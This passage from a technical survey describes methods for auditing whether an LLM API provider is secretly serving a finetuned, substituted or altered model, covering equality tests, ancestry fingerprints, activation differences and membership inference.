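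This monitoring was much less sensitive than the laboratory version of the test. To avoid false alarms, Chauvin and colleagues reported a change only if the average logprob difference exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. A difference of 1.0 means a typical token's probability changed by a factor of about 2.7. A light finetune would probably change the probabilities by a few percent, so this monitoring would have missed it.

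The border-input method, which looks for broken ties between tokens, is more sensitive to small changes in the weights. In early 2026, Chauvin and colleagues used it on 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes, one of which they could confirm from a public changelog. On January 29, Together AI had begun redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B, a different model with about twice as many parameters. Anyone auditing the running example's model there would have correctly rejected equality, but the cause was the redirection rather than finetuning or deceit. Two more changes, on endpoints serving a DeepSeek model, may reflect a similar redirection, since Together AI had announced one for that model six days earlier.

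Accidental faults can also look like dishonest routing by a provider. Chauvin and colleagues cite infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded Claude's responses and went unnoticed for weeks. At the peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. An audit at that time might have found a minority of odd responses among many normal ones, the pattern that counts as evidence of substitution in API-TAIL.

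Another 2026 monitoring project, *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, reports large differences in stability between providers of the same model, and even within one provider. Miao and colleagues (October 2026) ran their test in a controlled comparison of models and did not audit commercial resellers.

None of these audits showed that a provider had secretly finetuned a model on instructions. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because the monitors would have missed a finetune that was already in place when they started, and the other tests also pick up too many differences that have other causes. Five of the eight changes from early 2026 are still unexplained. Each could be a finetune, a software update or new graphics cards, and three one-word answers a day to a handful of prompts can't show which.

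## Recognising instruction finetuning in particular

A failed equality test shows only that a service's responses differ from the original model's. Before concluding that someone finetuned the original on instructions and answers, the auditor has to establish four more claims, each with rival explanations.

| Claim | Rival explanations |
|---|---|
| The difference comes from the weights | A hidden system prompt, another temperature, different software |
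| The weights descend from the original's | A different model, perhaps a close relative |
| Someone changed them by further training | Quantization, or merging with another model's weights |
| The training used instructions and answers | Reinforcement learning, or more training on general text |

If each of the four claims is 90% probable given the ones above it, the probability that all four hold is only about 66%. An auditor who can download the audited model can rule out serving differences by running both models on the same software with the same prompt. An auditor with only API access has to assess all four claims from the API's responses.

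### Tests of ancestry

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, test whether one model derives from another using only the first token of each response. Finetuning usually leaves most of a model's top choices in place, so a finetuned model should agree with its parent more often than with unrelated models. The auditor sends $T$ random prompts to the suspected parent $f$ and the audited model $g$, avoiding prompts with an obvious continuation. At temperature 0, their agreement is

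$$\mu(f,g)=\frac1T\sum_{j=1}^{T}\mathbf 1\{f(x_j)=g(x_j)\}$$

No fixed level of agreement proves descent, because unrelated models also agree on many tokens. The auditor also measures the audited model's agreement with several control models, and concludes that the audited model descends from $f$ only if its agreement with $f$ is significantly higher than with every control. With 100 prompts, 70% agreement with $f$ and 50% with the closest control would be a gap of about three standard errors.

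In two collections with more than 600 models in total, the test found 80 to 90% of all parent-child pairs, and 90 to 95% of the pairs it identified were correct. The models had at most 4 billion parameters, and nobody had altered them to evade the test.

In the running example, anyone can make another chat model from the pretrained-only checkpoint behind Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. That model would probably agree with the Instruct model more than a Llama or Qwen model would, even though neither chat model descends from the other. An auditor should therefore include the pretrained-only checkpoint and its other known finetunes among the controls. Even then the answer may be unclear, as it was when Zeng and colleagues ranked candidate parents with the kernel test. Agreement is also symmetric, so it can't show which model came first, though release dates often can.

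Han, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SetPrint*, look instead at how two models react to typing errors. They take four programming prompts and make four altered versions of each by swapping neighbouring letters in five words. Each model answers every version ten times, for 200 responses in all. A text encoder turns the responses into vectors. For each altered prompt $i$, the researchers subtract the average vector for the clean prompt from the average for the altered one and scale the result to length 1. Calling these changes $r_i^S$ for the suspected source and $r_i^T$ for the target, the score over all $K=16$ alterations is

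$$\tau=\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K} r_i^S\cdot r_i^T-\bar r^{\,S}\cdot\bar r^{\,T}$$

where the bars denote averages. The first term is large when the same error pushes both models' responses in the same direction. The second removes the part of the change that any error would cause. When Han and colleagues shuffled the alterations so that they no longer matched, the score did no better than chance.

They tested the score on 13 source models and 149 targets, including finetuned and quantized descendants and unrelated models. The table compares the score with the kernel test and REEF, a method that compares the models' internal activations.

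| Method | Access | AUC | Descendants found at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| REEF | Activations | 0.896 | 63% |
| SetPrint | Text | 0.776 | 40% |
| Kernel test | Text | 0.661 | 33% |

The kernel test's low score is expected, because it is designed to detect changes that an ancestry test has to ignore. But SetPrint also misses 60% of descendants at a false-alarm rate that an auditor might want before accusing anyone. These figures combine all kinds of descendant, so finetuned models alone could be easier or harder to detect. The figures aren't directly comparable with the better-looking results of Nikolić and colleagues, because the share of correct identifications depends on how many related pairs a benchmark contains.

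A developer can make ancestry easier to check by planting a fingerprint before release, typically a secret prompt that the model learns to answer in a particular way. *KinGuard* (2026) reports how well several kinds of fingerprint survived two passes of LoRA finetuning on public instruction datasets, including all 52,000 Alpaca records. The finetuning erased one older kind, Chain&Hash. KinGuard's own fingerprint, which is a body of knowledge instead of a single trigger and reply, lasted better than the others. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar experiment in which most fingerprints survived finetuning on Alpaca or on medical conversations. Finetuning on five hundred records should do less damage than finetuning on 52,000. The developer must plant the fingerprint in advance and give the auditor the secret prompt, so the method can't help with a model already released without a fingerprint.

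### A matching fingerprint and a failed equality test

An auditor could try to combine two tests, one that a finetuned copy should pass and one that it should fail. KBF, the method of Fang and colleagues, seems suitable for the first role because it tests factual recall instead of writing style. Its questions cover facts at the edge of what the claimed model can recall, such as the boiling point of an uncommon solvent. Most models can recall the common facts, and no model answers the most obscure questions consistently. In between are questions to which one model keeps giving the same answer, sometimes a wrong one, while others answer differently. In a comparison of four models, each repeated its own recorded answers 84 to 93% of the time, and the others matched them 44 to 79% of the time.

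The auditor measures how often the genuine model disagrees with its own recorded answers and calculates a 99% upper confidence bound, $p_0$, on that rate. If $k$ of the audited model's $n$ answers differ from the recorded ones, the p-value is the probability of at least $k$ disagreements when each answer differs with probability $p_0$. This test detected all 155 substitutions of a model in the same price tier or a cheaper one, and raised no false alarms in 16 checks of genuine endpoints.

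A light instruction finetune would probably leave most of these answers unchanged, since Lin and colleagues found that tuning rarely changes tokens that state facts. A finetuned copy should then pass KBF and fail the kernel test. These experiments did not test this prediction, because the substitutes were other models rather than finetuned copies of the claimed one.

Even if the prediction is right, a genuine model running under a different configuration can produce the same pattern. Fang and colleagues tested five genuine models under six configurations, which varied the role prompt, the temperature and whether the prompt included retrieved documents. KBF passed the models in all 30 trials, while the kernel test rejected them in 29. Passing a knowledge test but failing an equality test therefore suggests that a model has the same knowledge as the original but behaves differently, which could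 describe either a finetuned copy or the original with a new system prompt.

Passing KBF doesn't prove descent either. When the substitute was more expensive than the claimed model, the test missed 13 of 85 substitutions. In ten of those, the claimed model was GPT-4.1-nano, a small model. A stronger model can pass by knowing the same facts. Shared mistakes would be better evidence of ancestry, because two independently trained models are less likely to give the same wrong boiling point than the same correct one. Fang and colleagues mention other work that uses shared mistakes this way. They also cite a demonstration that a provider can finetune a cheap model to imitate another model's fingerprint.

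IRIS, the random-string test of Zhang and colleagues, is a poor test of ancestry because it usually detects a difference even when the same weights run at another provider. It may also miss a light finetune. Its main experiments substituted whole models, and 54 of the 272 pairs of commercial models were too similar to test reliably, including some close relatives.

### Behaviour that suggests tuning

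Direct, polite answers suggest that a model presented as pretrained-only has been tuned. According to Lin and colleagues, an untuned model may respond to a question by repeating it, adding further questions, supplying background, or answering it clumsily.

A hidden prompt can also produce direct and polite answers. Lin and colleagues placed a system prompt and three fixed examples ahead of each question. Each example answer acknowledges the question, lists detailed points, and ends with an engaging summary. With this prompt and no change to its weights, Mistral-7B scored higher than the Mistral-7B-Instruct of the time in their evaluation on 1,000 instructions. Direct answers and assistant phrasing are therefore weak evidence of instruction finetuning when the auditor can't see the full prompt. If the service reports its input token count, an unexpectedly high count would reveal the extra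 text, although a dishonest provider could falsify it.

Chat template markers should be harder to imitate with an ordinary prompt. A model trained on complete conversations learns to write a marker at the end of its turn, and some models learn to write other markers too. Ansari found that in the smallest Qwen3 model, the marker that opens the reasoning had a probability of 0.99965 as the first token of a reply. A pretrained-only model that had never seen such a marker would be unlikely to write it. An auditor with logprobs could give the model a plain question and answer, without the template, and check the probability that the end marker comes next. A high probability could also mean that the model is copying markers from a hidden prompt that contains whole conversations. Most chat services also remove the markers from the text they return, so the auditor would see only that the answer stopped.

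Concentrated choices are rather better at distinguishing tuning from the effect of a prompt. The tuned models in Ansari's study had different favourite numbers, but they all avoided round ones. Pretrained-only models typically chose multiples of ten about as often as chance would predict, and tuned ones at most 12% as often. For numbers from 1 to 100, excluding 100 itself, that is roughly 9% of answers against 1% or less. In 50 answers, a typical pretrained-only model has about a 1% chance of never choosing such a number, while a tuned one has more than a 50% chance.

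The pretrained-only models didn't avoid round numbers in this way even though Ansari gave them two worked examples before the question, so examples that merely get a model to answer don't produce the habit. A longer prompt in the style of an assistant might produce it, and an instruction to avoid round numbers would. The habit also doesn't point to instruction finetuning alone, because many of the tuned models had probably gone through reinforcement learning as well.

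These signs are of little use when the original model is already an assistant, as Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 is. In that case, the subject or style of the new training data may be a better guide.

### Inferring the training data from the responses

Rane (2026) tried to infer the subject of a finetuned model's training data from its answers to unrelated questions, in *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*. Rane made 36 LoRA finetunes of one small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, on 18 datasets of medicine, code, mathematics, non-English text or stories. Each finetune answered 200 neutral prompts, such as a request to describe a morning routine. Rane then trained a simple classifier to predict the subject from each model's response lengths, common-token frequencies and average text-encoder output.

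Rane always tested the classifier on models finetuned on a dataset that was left out of the classifier's training, so that it could not succeed merely by recognising the dataset. The classifier identified the right subject for 64% of the models, compared with 20% for guessing. The 95% interval is wide, from 42 to 86%, because the models come in pairs trained on the same data. The classifier most often confused code and mathematics.

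This is evidence that finetuning changes unrelated answers in a recognisable way, but the classifier only chose among the five subjects. Every model in the test was a finetune, so the test didn't measure whether the classifier could distinguish finetuning from quantization or a system prompt. Each finetune also used 1.5 million tokens. If Alpaca records average about 100 tokens, 500 of them contain about 50,000, a thirtieth as many, and their mixture of subjects would be harder to classify.

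An auditor with the original's weights could adapt the method to identify how the audited model was changed. They would make several dozen altered versions of the original, some finetuned on public instruction datasets, others quantized, given a system prompt, or trained by reinforcement learning. A classifier trained on these versions' responses could estimate which kind of change best explains the audited model's responses. The auditor would need to test the classifier on kinds of data and prompts absent from its training, as in Rane's experiment, and it could still fail if the actual change was of a kind the auditor had left out.

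### Comparing weights and activations

If the auditor can download the model, they can subtract the original's weights from its weights, and the differences can show how someone changed it. After LoRA training at rank 64, the difference in each weight matrix has at most 64 nonzero singular values (the sizes of its independent components), apart from noise due to rounding. A full finetune normally produces many more. Quantization rounds the weights to a coarse grid, so no difference is larger than the rounding step allows. These patterns help to separate training from other changes, but low rank doesn't distinguish instruction finetuning from reinforcement learning, because a LoRA trained either way has it.

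Someone who wants to hide the model's origin can reorder its internal units without changing its outputs, which makes subtracting one model's weights from the other's meaningless. Fingerprints avoid this problem if they use quantities that reordering doesn't change. *AdaptPrint* (2026) describes one, HuRef, which uses combinations of weights that stay stable during training. *SELF* (2025) uses singular values and eigenvalues. In its experiments, the fingerprint of Llama-2-7B changed little even after finetuning heavy enough to damage the model's performance. Such a fingerprint is much more direct evidence than text that one model descends from another, but because it is designed to change little under finetuning, it can't show what the finetuning was.

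Activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads a text, can reveal more about the data. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran the original and the finetuned model on 10,000 passages of ordinary text. At each of the first five token positions $j$, they averaged the difference in the middle layer:

$$\bar\delta_j=\text{average of}\;\big(h_j^{\text{finetuned}}-h_j^{\text{original}}\big)$$

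They then added a multiple of this average difference to the finetuned model's activations while the model answered an unrelated request. The output often resembled the training data. For example, a model trained on false facts about baking began to write about a cake-baking method when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist. A related technique translated the difference directly into words such as "culinary".

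The researchers gave these results to an AI agent and asked it what the training had been about. After asking the models five further questions, the agent identified the general topic for 30 of 33 finetuned models. An agent without the activation results identified it for only 39% of them, even with 50 questions.

Narrow finetuning left readable traces, but broad finetuning in the style of chat tuning left little or no detectable trace. Minder and colleagues think the traces arise when all the training examples share a topic, because the model can lower its loss by representing that topic all the time. When they mixed in an equal amount of ordinary web text, the agent could no longer reliably identify the topic. Training on 500 tax questions might therefore leave a readable trace, while training on 500 varied Alpaca records might not. The activations would still differ, but not in a way that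 reveals a recognisable subject.

Identifying the topic of the training data would not prove that the training used instructions and answers, since 20 of the 33 models were trained on synthetic documents. The altered responses sometimes reproduce the format of the training data as well as its subject, so they may hint at the type of training, but Minder and colleagues graded the agent mainly on content.

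### Testing candidate training records

The most direct evidence about the training data comes from *membership inference*, which tests whether a particular text was in it. A model usually gives a higher probability to text it has trained on, but a well-written answer may have a high probability anyway. An auditor with both models can correct for this by taking the difference

$$D(y\mid x)=\log P_{\text{audited}}(y\mid x)-\log P_{\text{original}}(y\mid x)$$

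for a candidate instruction $x$ and its answer $y$. An audit suits this method because the original is exactly the "before" model it needs. The correction also deals with the possibility that the original's own developer had already used the record.

Yin, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction*, test whether a text was in a model's training data by training the model further. They show it the start of the text and use reinforcement learning to reward continuations that resemble the real ending. They also reward resemblance to the endings of other candidate texts, to avoid simply teaching the model the real ending. Texts from the original training data should be easier to reconstruct. The method requires access to the model's weights because it changes them.

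For a test on real instruction data, the researchers used Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model whose developers published their instruction mix. The candidates came from Aya, a multilingual collection, and from WildChat, the source of the prompts in the rank test. The mix included only some of the conversations in these collections, so the researchers could compare included and excluded records from the same source. This is better than comparing old and new texts, where a method can succeed by detecting differences in date or subject. However, the developers' reasons for leaving some conversations out could still affect the results.

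In a more controlled test, Yin and colleagues finetuned Tulu 2 on problems from the 2021 to 2024 editions of AIME, a mathematics competition, and used the 2025 problems as non-members. Their method had an AUC of 0.859, compared with 0.727 for sampling continuations without further training. In another test, the members were DeepSeek-R1 answers that a model had been trained on, and the non-members were a Gemini model's answers to the same questions. The AUC was 0.984, which may partly reflect how easy it is to recognise DeepSeek-R1's style.

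Membership inference cannot find private training records that the auditor has never seen. It is more useful when the auditor suspects a particular public dataset, though the signal is weak if the provider trained on only a small sample of it. If the provider used 500 of Alpaca's 52,000 records, fewer than one in 100 of the records tested were used in training. If being used in training raises a record's score by one standard deviation, the average over the whole dataset rises by only 0.0096 standard deviations, about twice the standard error.

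Training on some Alpaca records would probably also raise the probability of other answers in the same style. This makes it harder to tell which records the provider used, but it could help an auditor who only wants to know what kind of data it was. The auditor could compare the average of $D$ on answers from several instruction datasets with its average on ordinary text. A rise confined to one dataset's answers would suggest training on similar data. The auditor could also check the probability of the instructions. It may fall if the provider trained only on the answers, as Chatterjee and colleagues observed, whereas training on general text of the same kind should raise the probability of both instructions and answers. This check doesn't work if the provider trained on the instructions too.

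### A base model that has already seen instructions

Some developers include instruction data in pretraining and release the result as a base model. If a service runs that checkpoint unchanged, an equality test correctly finds no difference between the audited model and the original. Whether the checkpoint is "pretrained only" is a question about how it was trained, and answering it would require a comparison with the same model trained without the instruction data, which normally doesn't exist. If the developer has published a checkpoint from before the instruction data was added, the auditor can compare the two, but the later one will usually have been trained on a lot of other new text as well.

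Behaviour without a chat template is an uncertain guide, because a small share of instruction data can have a large effect in the right context. Suppose that a fraction $\lambda$ of the pretraining text consists of instruction records. Let $a(x)$ be the probability that such a record contains the text $x$, and $w(x)$ the probability that other text does. A model that has learned these frequencies will continue $x$ in the manner of an instruction record with probability

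$$\frac{\lambda\,a(x)}{\lambda\,a(x)+(1-\lambda)\,w(x)}$$

With $\lambda=0.01$, this is 1% for a text equally common in both sources. It rises to 91% for a text that is 1,000 times as common among instruction records, as one laid out like an Alpaca record might be. The same checkpoint could therefore ramble when given a bare question but answer like an assistant when the question follows an "Instruction" heading. An auditor should try several common layouts before deciding that a base model has seen no instruction data.

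A model that answers questions may not have been instruction finetuned, since it could have learned to answer from the forums, exam papers and lists of frequently asked questions in ordinary web text. The activation method is unlikely to help, because there is no earlier model whose activations can be subtracted, and the surrounding pretraining text would dilute any trace of instruction data.

The best evidence is the developer's own list of training data. Olmo 3's developers, for example, published their pretraining mix, Dolma 3, so anyone can search it for instruction records. Without such a list, an auditor can apply membership inference to public instruction datasets, but the method's accuracy on pretraining data varies widely. Yin and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.924 on scientific papers from Dolma 3, where the non-members were newer papers, and only 0.606 on Wikipedia articles chosen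 to reduce such differences in date. Even a convincing match might be accidental, because a developer who collects web pages for pretraining can pick up copies of Alpaca and similar datasets without intending to teach the model to follow instructions.
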